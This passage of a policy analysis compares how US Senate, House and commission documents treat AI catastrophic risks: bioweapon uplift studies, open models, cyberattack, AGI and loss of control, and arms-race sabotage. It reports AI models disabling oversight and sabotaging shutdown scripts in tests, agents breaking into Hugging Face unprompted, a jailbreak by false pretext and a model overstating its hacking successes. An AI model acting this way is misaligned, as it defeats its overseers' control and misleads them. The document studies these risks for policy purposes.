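The licensing requirement would put little burden on small companies, since few of them can afford that much computation, but officials who would be blamed for a disaster have good reason to delay approving licences. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the framework but argued that it should go further and cover failures of control as well as misuse.

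### The bill of December 2024

On 19 December 2024, two days after the House report, the same four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, confirms that they based it on the framework. They settled on the Department of Commerce for oversight, added radiological weapons to the risks covered, and replaced the licence with a power to stop a release.

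The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under an official with national security experience. The office would design a test, and the developer would run it and send in the results. The office could then review the model for up to 90 days and prohibit its release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the dangers. A developer who disagreed could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill counts publishing an open model as a release.

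The sponsors would also require the office to estimate a *baseline risk*, meaning a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat without a frontier model. The test would then measure how far the new model raised the risk above this baseline. A model that only repeats a recipe available in a library would add little risk, because people can already find the recipe without it.

The baseline would move over time, because it includes what people can do with models below the threshold. On 26 December 2024, a week after the senators introduced the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, an open model that compared well with leading American ones. By the company's figures, training it took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 percent of the threshold, so the office would not have reviewed it. If such a model helped weapons makers, that help would have become part of the baseline, and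 the next large American model would have looked safer by comparison.

The Secretary of Commerce would have had to recommend any changes to the threshold at least every two years, based on what models could do, so the sponsors seem to have expected it to go out of date. They were less flexible about the kinds of risk. The office could study unforeseen dangers and report on them to Congress, but it could require developers to test only for CBRN and cyber risks.

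The bill would also have required data centres with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second to report to the office. At full speed, such a data centre would pass 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs might reach 40 percent of full speed, so they would take about a month. Officials would therefore have known of most places where a company could train a frontier model quickly.

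The bill did not advance beyond the Senate Commerce Committee. *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), a legislative record kept by the American Institute of Physics, lists only its introduction. That Congress had two weeks left when the bill was introduced, and Romney was retiring, so the sponsors are unlikely to have expected a vote. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, from which the sponsors had taken the threshold, on his first day in office in January 2025.

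### What the studies of early 2024 measured

Two experiments from January 2024 had already used the comparison the bill depends on. In each, some people tried to plan a biological attack with only the internet, while others could also use a language model.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, recruited 15 teams of three people. Each team played a malicious group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, in one of four scenarios. Teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023.

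Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9, once for the biology and once for the operation. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with 8 for its operation and 2 for its biology gets √(8 × 2) = 4, while an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower score is sensible because a well-organised attack with a harmless germ would still fail.

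Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the teams with and without a model. When a model gave an alarming answer, people could generally find the same information online. But the teams varied a lot in skill and approach, which probably affected the results more than any model could. Each scenario also had only one team without a model, so an unusually good one could have hidden a real effect.

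OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the other experiment, which was larger and shorter. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had GPT-4, and the experts in that half used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone had five hours for five tasks that together covered the process of making a biological threat. The human graders did not know who had used the model.

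With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and the model did not save time. Some of the gain in completeness may be only because language models write longer answers than people taking notes.

A result that is not significant may mean that there was no effect, or that the experiment was too small to find it. OpenAI compared about 25 experts who had the model with 25 who did not. Groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of two points, the model would have had to add about 1.6 points for the experiment to detect it reliably, nearly twice what OpenAI observed. OpenAI recognised this and warned against relying on significance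 alone. It was also testing its own product, but its conclusion that GPT-4 might give experts some help was less favourable to the company than RAND's would have been.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that RAND had probably overstated its result in concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because it had tested only planning. Neither study required anyone to grow anything, which limits both the comforting and the alarming readings of them. MITRE (2024), a research organisation that works for the government, argued that most people who wanted to use AI in this way would lack the equipment, the materials and the *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill learned by doing laboratory work.

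The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, but its biological attacks failed, partly because its members did not understand the bacterium they were using. If that was what stopped them, a patient expert adviser is the kind of help they needed. Researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, began to study whether AI could provide such help in July 2024. According to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), they were testing how well GPT-4o helped people with standard laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive.

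### The Commerce Department on open models

The same executive order had asked the Commerce Department what to do about powerful open models. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, responded on 30 July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the open models then available. Officials would collect and evaluate evidence, act on it, and keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later.

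Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quoted the officials' admission that they could offer "relatively little insight" into future models. They also thought it extremely difficult to measure *marginal risk*, how much danger an open model adds to what people could do without it. Marginal risk is nearly the same idea as the baseline in the Romney bill.

The House task force took much the same position five months later. This was reasonable in 2024, because the experiments had found little effect and open models clearly benefited universities and small companies that could not afford to train their own. But nobody can recall an open model, so the quick response NTIA wanted would help only if officials tested a model before its release or could use one generation of models to predict what the next would do.

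### What developers and governments have found since

By mid-2025, the largest American developers no longer described the risk as small. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" level in its risk framework, because they might help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said the company did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. That position is incompatible with the demonstrable-harm rule, at least if the rule requires that someone has already been harmed.

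Soon afterwards OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and run programs as well as answer questions. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a charity that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI classed the system as having high capability in biology. OpenAI did this as a precaution and said it had no definitive proof that the system could help a beginner do severe harm. In May 2025 Anthropic had similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

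These decisions are evidence of what the developers believed, but they do not directly show what a terrorist could do. A company might even gain from advertising how powerful its product is. However, the safeguards cost money and inconvenience legitimate biologists, so the companies did more than make claims about the risk.

In December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI models and the internet than with the internet alone. In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI had found no significant effect on any kind of planning.

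Laboratory work has proved harder for AI to improve. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Half could use leading AI models, and the rest could use only the internet. Four people with AI and five without it completed the core steps. People with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but a terrorist would need to complete all of them. So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and AI companies have since released much stronger models.

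Skilled people may benefit more from the models. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 proposed changes that made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times as efficient. The work was benign and covered only one procedure, but it matters here because people who used GPT-4 in the company's January 2024 experiment had produced hardly any original methods.

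"Limited evidence" is out of date as a description of the information models can provide and explain, but it still fairly describes what beginners can do in a laboratory. There is no publicly known case of anyone carrying out a biological attack with help from AI. The House finding was specifically about restricting open models, and the case for doing so has become stronger. American developers now use filters and monitoring on their best models because they think the models may be dangerous without them. An equally capable open model would not have that protection, and open models have tended to trail the best closed ones by months.

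OpenAI tried to measure this danger before it published an open model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that had not reached the company's "high" level, so OpenAI published gpt-oss. This was a better test than asking the model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, since an attacker would also retrain it. No American law required the test, and a developer elsewhere can publish a model without one.

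The American government has tested some of those foreign models after their release. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, reported on DeepSeek's open models. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Compliance does not prove that the answers were useful. Users could also remove the refusals from an open model, and the center had no power to stop anyone from downloading it.

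Federal policy remains close to what NTIA and the task force recommended. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and directed agencies to evaluate the most advanced systems for biological and cyber risks. It also asked that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders and customers. Such screening can stop an attacker whether the advice came from an open or a closed model.

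### Cyberattack

The Romney framework listed cyberattack as one of four dangers and ranked it equally with nuclear weapons. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote more about American cyber strength than about American vulnerability to attack, and encouraged legislation to strengthen the use of AI in US cyber operations. It also suggested exploring a centre where AI companies and the government could exchange warnings, as banks and electricity companies already do. The House task force treated cyberattack mainly as a problem of securing federal systems, in its chapter on government use of AI.

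A practical reason to treat cyberattack differently from biology is that defenders can use the same models as attackers. An attacker who finds a flaw in a hospital's software can break in, but the hospital's staff can use the same model to find the flaw and repair it. A rule that kept capable models from everyone would therefore hurt the hospital as well. But repairs take time. If a model finds 50 flaws in an afternoon, the attacker needs only one, and the hospital may have to test every repair before installing it on equipment that patients depend on.

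Cyberattacks also don't require laboratory work, as biological weapons do. A model that can write a working attack can often run it too, so test scores are a better guide to real danger than they are in biology. The British institute found in 2025 that models completed half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. That year it tested the first model to complete a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience.

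In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code software against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers got past the model's safeguards by pretending to be testing a client's security. The model's output overstated its successes and sometimes included passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

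This case meets even the strictest reading of the task force's rule, because there were victims. The hackers used a closed model, so its developer, Anthropic, could see what they were doing and shut their accounts. If they had run an open model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had no activity to examine.

All these cases are misuse. The Romney bill's test for cyber risk is also designed for misuse, since it compares what a person can do with and without the model. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

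## Artificial general intelligence and loss of control

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone misusing them, so the break-in was closer to loss of control. Loss of control becomes more likely as systems become more capable. Unlike a program that can only play chess, one that can find flaws in software, rent servers and write persuasive emails has several ways out of the computer it runs on.

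AGI and loss of control usually come up together, but they are separate subjects, since a system well short of AGI can escape its operators' control and AGI might follow its instructions exactly. The senators wanted Congress to study AGI before making policy on it, while the Commission wanted the government to race to develop it. The House task force's report has no chapter on either subject.

| Document | Place of AGI | What Congress should do about it | Loss of control |
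|---|---|---|---|
| Senate roadmap | Two items under National Security | Define it, estimate its likelihood and risks, then make policy | Not named; one item on long-term risks |
| House report | No chapter | No separate programme | No chapter |
| Commission report | First recommendation | Fund a race to acquire it | No condition about control in the recommendation |

### The senators' request for a definition

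The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group mentioned AGI in two places, both under National Security. In the first, the senators acknowledged that intelligence agencies were monitoring adversaries' work on AI, including AGI, and encouraged laws to strengthen and continue that monitoring. In the second, they asked committees to define AGI with the help of experts, assess how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and base a policy on their findings.

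Listing the request under national security affects which committees would probably handle it. National security belongs mainly to the armed services and intelligence committees, whose members spend much of their time on what adversaries can do. But the request covers the risks of anyone developing AGI, and an American company could create those risks as easily as a Chinese one.

The senators had good reason to start with a definition, because experts disagree about what AGI means and what threshold would count as achieving it. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that ranks systems by whether they outperform 50, 90, 99 or 100 percent of skilled adults.

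A legal definition of AGI would also have to be hard for companies to evade. Suppose Congress defined AGI as a system that matches people at every intellectual task, and required an inspection before any company switched one on. A company could legally avoid inspection by finding one task its system still failed, such as reading the time from a photograph of an old clock.

Classifying systems by capability, as the senators preferred, would avoid the need to decide whether a system is AGI. An inspector can instead test whether it can copy itself to another computer or hide its activity from its operators. But the senators expressed that preference under "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", where they did not mention AGI, and they did not connect it to their passage on AGI.

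*Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, the Senate AI working group's May 2024 roadmap, asked committees to estimate the likelihood of AGI and the magnitude of its risks. A committee that made only those two estimates could miss the most useful number, which is the chance that AGI goes badly if someone builds it. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 40 percent chance of AGI within ten years and a 5 percent chance that people would then lose control of it. Her overall estimate of the risk is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2 percent. A colleague who puts the two chances at 80 percent and 1 percent gets 0.8 percent. His estimate is lower, even though he thinks AGI is twice as likely, because he expects the system to be easier to control. The difficulty of control is also the part of the risk that Congress could do something about, for instance by funding research or requiring tests.

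In the "Safeguarding" section, the senators mentioned long-term risks only alongside near-term ones, though they also wanted legislation to advance research on the risks of particular capabilities. Their advice to companies about meeting industry standards applies when they release a model. Loss of control could happen before then, while a developer is still testing a model or using it for its own research, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

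Defining AGI, estimating its risks and only then making policy is a sensible order if there is time for all three. The senators set no deadline and named no committee. Unlike the Commission, however, they left open the possibility of slowing AGI development.

### No chapter in the House report

The 15 chapters of the House task force's report cover topics such as farming and small business but not AGI. An appendix lists areas for future exploration, so the task force knew it had left subjects out. In the reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected, Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty complained that the report had put competition policy in that appendix.

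Other readers disagreed about how the task force viewed extreme risks. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, praised the report for rejecting alarmist "AI doom" scenarios. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, was pleased that it recognised some risks as "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist". Both could find support in the text, because the task force's two main tests, novelty and demonstrable harm, lead to opposite conclusions about loss of control. The problem is very new, since product safety law was not written for products that resist being switched off. The novelty test therefore implies that Congress should look hard at whether existing law is enough, while the harm test implies that it should deal with other issues first.

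The task force leaders' views may have had some influence. Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, had often told audiences that an army of evil robots was not the danger to worry about. Ted Lieu had sponsored a bill in 2023 to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control, which addresses only one way of losing control. Many of the groups following the task force also had more immediate worries. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, used the term "x-risk", short for existential risk, to describe America's weak protection of personal data.

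One of the task force's principles was to proceed incrementally, which works well when mistakes can be repaired. If Congress writes a poor rule on crop-spraying drones, some farmers lose money and the next Congress can amend it. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected that the task force's approach was *ex post*, meaning that regulators act after the harm, and that it left out basic guardrails early in development. She was mainly concerned about users, especially children, but her objection is stronger for a system that nobody can switch off, because regulators may have no chance to act afterwards.

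Some evidence from controlled tests was already available to the task force. In December 2024, the month of the House report, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published experiments with OpenAI's o1. In one of them, o1 tried to disable an oversight mechanism in about 5 percent of runs. The test conditions were far from ordinary use, since the testers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs and had left it able to disable the mechanism. In May 2025 another group, Palisade Research, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

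Neither experiment harmed anyone, and neither model was capable enough to evade human control for long, but the experiments showed that the behaviour was no longer purely speculative. A legislature that accepted test results as demonstration of a risk could have begun asking developers for them in 2025, without taking a view on when AGI would arrive.

### The Commission's programme

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It specified two tools, multiyear contracts and a DX rating, but did not specify a funding amount, a lead agency or a date.

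Congress usually approves spending one year at a time. A company that builds a data centre for a government project may need five years to finish it and longer to earn back the cost. It will hesitate to build if the next Congress can cancel the purchase. Broad authority to sign multiyear contracts reduces that risk. The commissioners had "leading" companies in mind, among others, so much of the money would probably have gone to firms already ahead.

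The DX rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The system lets the government make suppliers fill some orders before others. Orders rated DO go ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and orders rated DX go ahead of both. If a factory has orders for large electrical transformers from a hospital with no rating, a naval base with a DO rating, and a data centre for the AGI programme with a DX rating, the data centre gets the first transformer, even if it ordered last. The naval base gets the second and the hospital gets the third.

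The Pentagon reserves the DX priority rating for a short list of programmes. In 2007 it used the rating to speed up the supply of armoured trucks to protect troops in Iraq from roadside bombs, and new ballistic missile submarines have it too. The commissioners wanted it for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could mean chips, cooling equipment, transformers or gas turbines. A rating that covers so much loses some of its value, because two DX orders for the same turbine have no priority over each other. The AGI programme could also have ended up competing with the submarines.

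The Commission was less clear about what the programme should produce than about how to pay for it. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are two different thresholds, and they may be far apart. A system that did every kind of mental work as well as a typical professional, including drafting contracts and diagnosing patients, would meet the first but not the second, because the best lawyers and doctors would still be better. The definition therefore leaves unclear which threshold an official should use to decide whether a contractor has delivered AGI, though on a charitable reading the commissioners expected systems to meet the second soon after the first.

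The thresholds also carry different dangers. A system that equals ordinary workers at everything would disrupt the economy, but experts could still review its work. One that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task would also outperform the people assigned to oversee it, including at computer security and deception. Going by its wording, the Commission was asking Congress to fund this second kind of system, which would be harder to control.

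The comparison with the Manhattan Project has the same weakness. Its scientists knew what success would look like, and they saw it at the July 1945 test in New Mexico. They had also studied the worst possible outcome, calculating whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluding that it could not. They could do this because they understood the relevant physics fairly well. No one has a comparable theory of how an AI system more capable than its makers would behave, and the Commission did not ask Congress to fund the development of one.

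The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's own chapter on technology also gives mixed support for large state programmes. The Commission described Project 596, under which China built its atomic bomb in 1964, and later programmes that helped produce a supercomputer that was for a time the world's fastest. It credited Chinese state support with great benefits of scale in some industries but blamed it for the inefficiencies of central planning. Most of the successes it listed had a clear target, which AGI lacks under the Commission's definition.

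Lack of money was not obviously the obstacle either. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, much of it for AI. A federal programme might have added security against theft, faster permits for power plants, or control over what the companies did, but the Commission's text is about pace and scale.

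### Whether China was racing

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners behind the report, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the report on the day it came out and replied in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He wrote that the 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommended that the United States race to build it, and contained no evidence for Helberg's claim. The Commission wrote at length about Chinese chips, data and military AI, but a country can want all of those without trying to build AGI.

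China's 2017 national AI plan sets the goals of leading the world in AI by 2030 and building an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which Lovely valued at about $190 billion in today's dollars. A commercial forecast already put the Chinese market at $155 billion by 2030 without artificial general intelligence, so he took the target as a sign of ordinary industrial ambition. That comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, because the plan also sets a much more ambitious target of 10 trillion yuan for related industries. Even so, a government that expected to have AI better than every human expert would probably not define its goal by the size of an industry.

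He also found technical mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a closed model when it is a company. These mistakes do not affect the Commission's figures on chip factories, but they suggest that nobody with much knowledge of language models reviewed the final draft of a report whose main recommendation was about where those models were heading.

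Not all the evidence was public, which is a fair reply to Lovely. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission received classified briefings for its 2024 report and could put what it learned in a classified annex, so a lack of evidence in the published pages does not prove that the commissioners had seen none. But one commissioner later explained how the idea had come about, and his explanation did not rely on secret evidence.

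Michael Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that he had put the proposal to his fellow commissioners. He argued that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. DeepSeek had just provided a good example with a model that most Americans had not expected from a Chinese company.

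This is an argument for caution under uncertainty, and governments do prepare for dangers they cannot confirm. Its weakness is that no evidence could count against it. Under this argument, the United States should race even if spies find no Chinese AGI project, because it should assume they missed one. The same reasoning would also support preparing for the possibility that an American system turns out to be less controllable than its developers thought.

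Evidence since then has favoured a narrower version of Helberg's claim. Some Chinese companies were plainly trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called it his company's goal in interviews before the Commission reported, and the head of Alibaba called it his company's first aim in February 2025. There is much less public evidence that the Chinese government was directing a race. Its main AI policy of 2025 was about spreading AI through industry and public services, which fits the pattern Luong described in factories.

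### The commissioners' defence

In the same interview, Axios asked how the commissioners had considered the concern that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the technology: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week."

Most Americans would agree with Kuiken, but his answer did not address loss of control. Which government owns a system makes little difference if the system doesn't obey its owner. Kuiken also acknowledged that there were "definitely risks along the way", which the country would have to confront and discuss. He did not say when, and the Commission had not proposed a point in the programme for that discussion.

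When asked about regulation, Randy Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, said he thought the Trump administration wanted to free companies to work but was not "completely allergic" to rules as events unfolded. He would worry more if the country were "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

There is a better argument for the programme than either of them gave. Several American companies are competing to build AGI, and each has commercial reasons to cut its testing short. A single government project would remove some of that pressure. It could also protect the work with military-grade security, admit inspectors whom a company would keep out, and stop without losing customers to a rival if its scientists found something alarming. People who worry a great deal about loss of control have sometimes favoured a central project for these reasons.

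The Commission instead proposed contracts with several leading companies and left the rest to the executive branch. Kuiken compared this to the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which he described as contracts with industry. Companies did do much of the work on those projects. DuPont, for example, built the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb. But the Army chose the sites, owned the factories and decided who could know what. In AI the companies own most of the computers and employ most of the people who understand the models, so the same kind of contract would give the government much less control.

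### What the winner would do next

The essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, assumed for the sake of argument that the United States would reach AGI a year or two before China, and asked what would happen next. Other countries would learn that AGI was possible and would learn much about how to build it. They would rush to start their own programmes, and the winner would have only a short time to respond.

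Gwern listed several options for the United States in a comment that Obsolete reprinted. It could hack Chinese AI programmes on a huge scale, try to have the United Nations ban rival systems and back the ban with air strikes on China, license its AGI to Beijing as a kind of bribe, or simply enjoy a year of very fast economic growth before competitors arrived. The first two options risk a war, and the last two give the lead away. Gwern thought that asking the AGI for a plan was not a serious answer.

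The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. The United States tested its first in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In the four years between, American leaders proposed an agreement to control such weapons but neither reached one nor prevented the Soviet bomb. The American project also continued after its original purpose, to build a bomb before Germany did, had lost its urgency, since American investigators had good evidence by the end of 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one.

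Gwern also reported the impressions of Steve Hsu, an American physicist with long experience of China who had recently talked to investors, researchers and officials there. Hsu had found no interest in an AI arms race. The people he met were quietly confident that China could let the Americans go first, then copy the result and make it cheaply. If Hsu was right, an American programme intended to win an arms race might start one. One visitor's conversations are weak evidence of what a secretive government intends, though Hsu had no obvious reason to play down Chinese ambition, because he had praised the country's science for years.

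Supporters of a race reply to Gwern that AGI could do AI research, whereas the bomb did not help anyone design better bombs. If AGI made research ten times as fast, a leader with a one-year head start would make ten years' worth of ordinary progress before its rival reached the leader's starting point. The winner's advantage might then be permanent, and it would not need an exit plan.

This reply makes loss of control more worrying. If ten years of progress happens in one year and the number of people checking it stays the same, each new system gets about a tenth of the scrutiny. The prospect of a permanent American advantage would also give China a very strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

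### Sabotage as a response to a race

Former Google head Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, and Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks made that last point in a March 2025 paper, "Superintelligence Strategy". The paper warned that an American attempt to gain exclusive control of superhuman AI could provoke fierce retaliation from China, perhaps a cyberattack, as TechCrunch reported in *Eric Schmidt argues against a Manhattan Project for AGI*. Schmidt and Wang did not oppose competition with China. Schmidt had chaired the commission from which the senators took their figure of $32 billion a year, and Wang's company sold its services to the Pentagon.

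The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" predicted that rival states would settle into a form of deterrence it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, others would sabotage it. They might begin with spying and quiet interference in training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and, at worst, bomb the data centres. Because each country could expect to be sabotaged, none would try.

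The argument depends on an attack's chance of success and on how much Chinese leaders think they would lose if an American project built AGI, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose they think the project has a 50 percent chance of success, and that they would lose 100 units of whatever they value if it succeeded. An attack with a 40 percent chance of stopping the project prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 units, or 20. If they expect to lose 15 in the crisis that follows, they attack. If better defences cut the attack's chance of success to 20 percent, it prevents an average loss of only 10, and they leave the project alone. They also leave it alone if they expect AGI to be more like a faster internet than a decisive weapon, and so think they would lose only 50 if the project succeeded.

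In the introduction to its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argued that almost no one could now dissuade Xi Jinping from actions that risked "igniting a catastrophic conflict". Anyone who believes this has a reason to be careful about announcing a programme whose success Xi would regard as a disaster, because he might respond by attacking.

Critics doubted that sabotage would deter anyone reliably. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND soon questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everybody can see, but a government would have to sabotage an AGI project before the AGI exists, based on guesses about what is happening inside a building. It might miss a real project or attack a harmless one, such as a large model for weather forecasting.

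Sabotage may also cause only a delay. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, but Iran installed more. An AI developer whose data centre burned down would still have its researchers and, if it kept copies elsewhere, its models. It could spread the next training run over several sites, and its government might retaliate.

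These objections weaken the case for relying on mutual sabotage to keep the peace. They are less effective as a defence of the Commission's programme, because even a failed attempt at sabotage can start a war. The warning against a Manhattan Project therefore holds if there is a fair chance that a frightened rival would attempt sabotage, whereas deterrence requires the threat to work nearly every time.

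The disagreement over what rivals could observe has continued. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody can be sure how close anyone is. It also considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive abilities available to more actors. If the ambiguous period is the main danger, governments would benefit more from ways to check each other's claims than from moving faster. The senators' request to define AGI then looks more practical, since two governments can't agree on what to watch for if neither has decided what AGI is.

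Neither side in the sabotage debate had to assume that AGI would escape human control, because the argument works just as well if the US government has perfect control of the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues discussed loss of control as a separate danger. They thought it was greatest if a country let AI systems carry out AI research at full speed with little human supervision, and a permanent lead depends on that same acceleration.

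### What became of the three treatments

Congress has come closest to following the senators. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials by April 2026. The committee must study the development of technologies that could lead to AGI, compare adversaries' progress, and prepare policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist. It must report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

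This study resembles the one the senators wanted and adds a deadline, but the Pentagon is conducting it for its own use. The study's members will probably ask how the armed forces should use advanced AI and guard against other countries' systems. They have little authority over a US company that trains the world's most capable model for commercial customers. The senators' choice of heading may have led Congress to assign the study to the Pentagon, or the study may be there only because the defence act is one of the few large bills Congress passes every year, so people often try to attach their proposals to it.

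The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025, goes much further on loss of control. Its sponsors, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, led the Senate subcommittee that heard testimony from Stuart Russell in 2023. The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine those who deployed a model without doing so at least $1 million a day. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that undermines human oversight or efforts to shut it down.

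The Romney bill of 2024 could have required tests only for CBRN and cyber risks, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill addresses that gap. However, it uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it would also miss smaller models. It also concentrates on deployment, although it would have the Energy Department plan for longer-term oversight and consider measures as drastic as nationalisation. It too will lapse if it has not passed by January 2027.

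Members who work on China have also begun to raise the subject. At a June 2025 hearing on AI held by the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of a highly advanced system that everyone would have to contend with. The committee's mandate is much like the Commission's, so the question evidently falls within the scope of such a body.

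The Commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project has lasted better than its proposal for a programme to acquire AGI. Foreign Policy reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, had called in a speech for an effort like the Manhattan Project for AI, because the country was in a technology race with China. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and described it as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Under the mission, the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform on which AI can speed up research in fields such as fusion and new materials. Acquiring AGI is not the mission's stated purpose.

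The Commission then moved on to other technologies. In 2025 it publicly recommended a large federal initiative for quantum technology, though its classified recommendation on the technology race could have included something on AGI. In 2026 it organised its AI work around the whole stack, from chips to models. China can gain ground in any of those layers without AGI, and no single achievement would decide the contest over them.

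## The same cases sorted under all three documents

The three documents use different headings, so the table compares them by showing where each one covers the same six cases. "No place" means that no heading or recommendation covers the case, although a general phrase about risk might be read to include it.

| Case | Senate roadmap | House report | Commission report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased lending model | High Impact Uses of AI: apply existing law, study gaps in financial rules, require representative data | Financial services; civil rights: keep consumer protections, have people review important decisions | No place |
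| A faked recording of a candidate | Elections and Democracy: watermarks, records of origin, voluntary protections before the vote | Content authenticity: review existing law, give victims tools | Chinese influence operations: a description, but no action in the technology chapter |
| A chatbot that helps a novice towards a biological weapon | Innovation, safeguarding and national security: fund defences, encourage testing, keep supplies from adversaries | Open and closed systems: evaluate the threat, monitor open models | No place for AI's part in it |
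| A military system that speeds up a crisis | National Security: consider a law on autonomous weapons, or notice of their use | National security: oversight of autonomous weapons, international cooperation | Chinese military decisions: a reason for Chinese caution, but no action |
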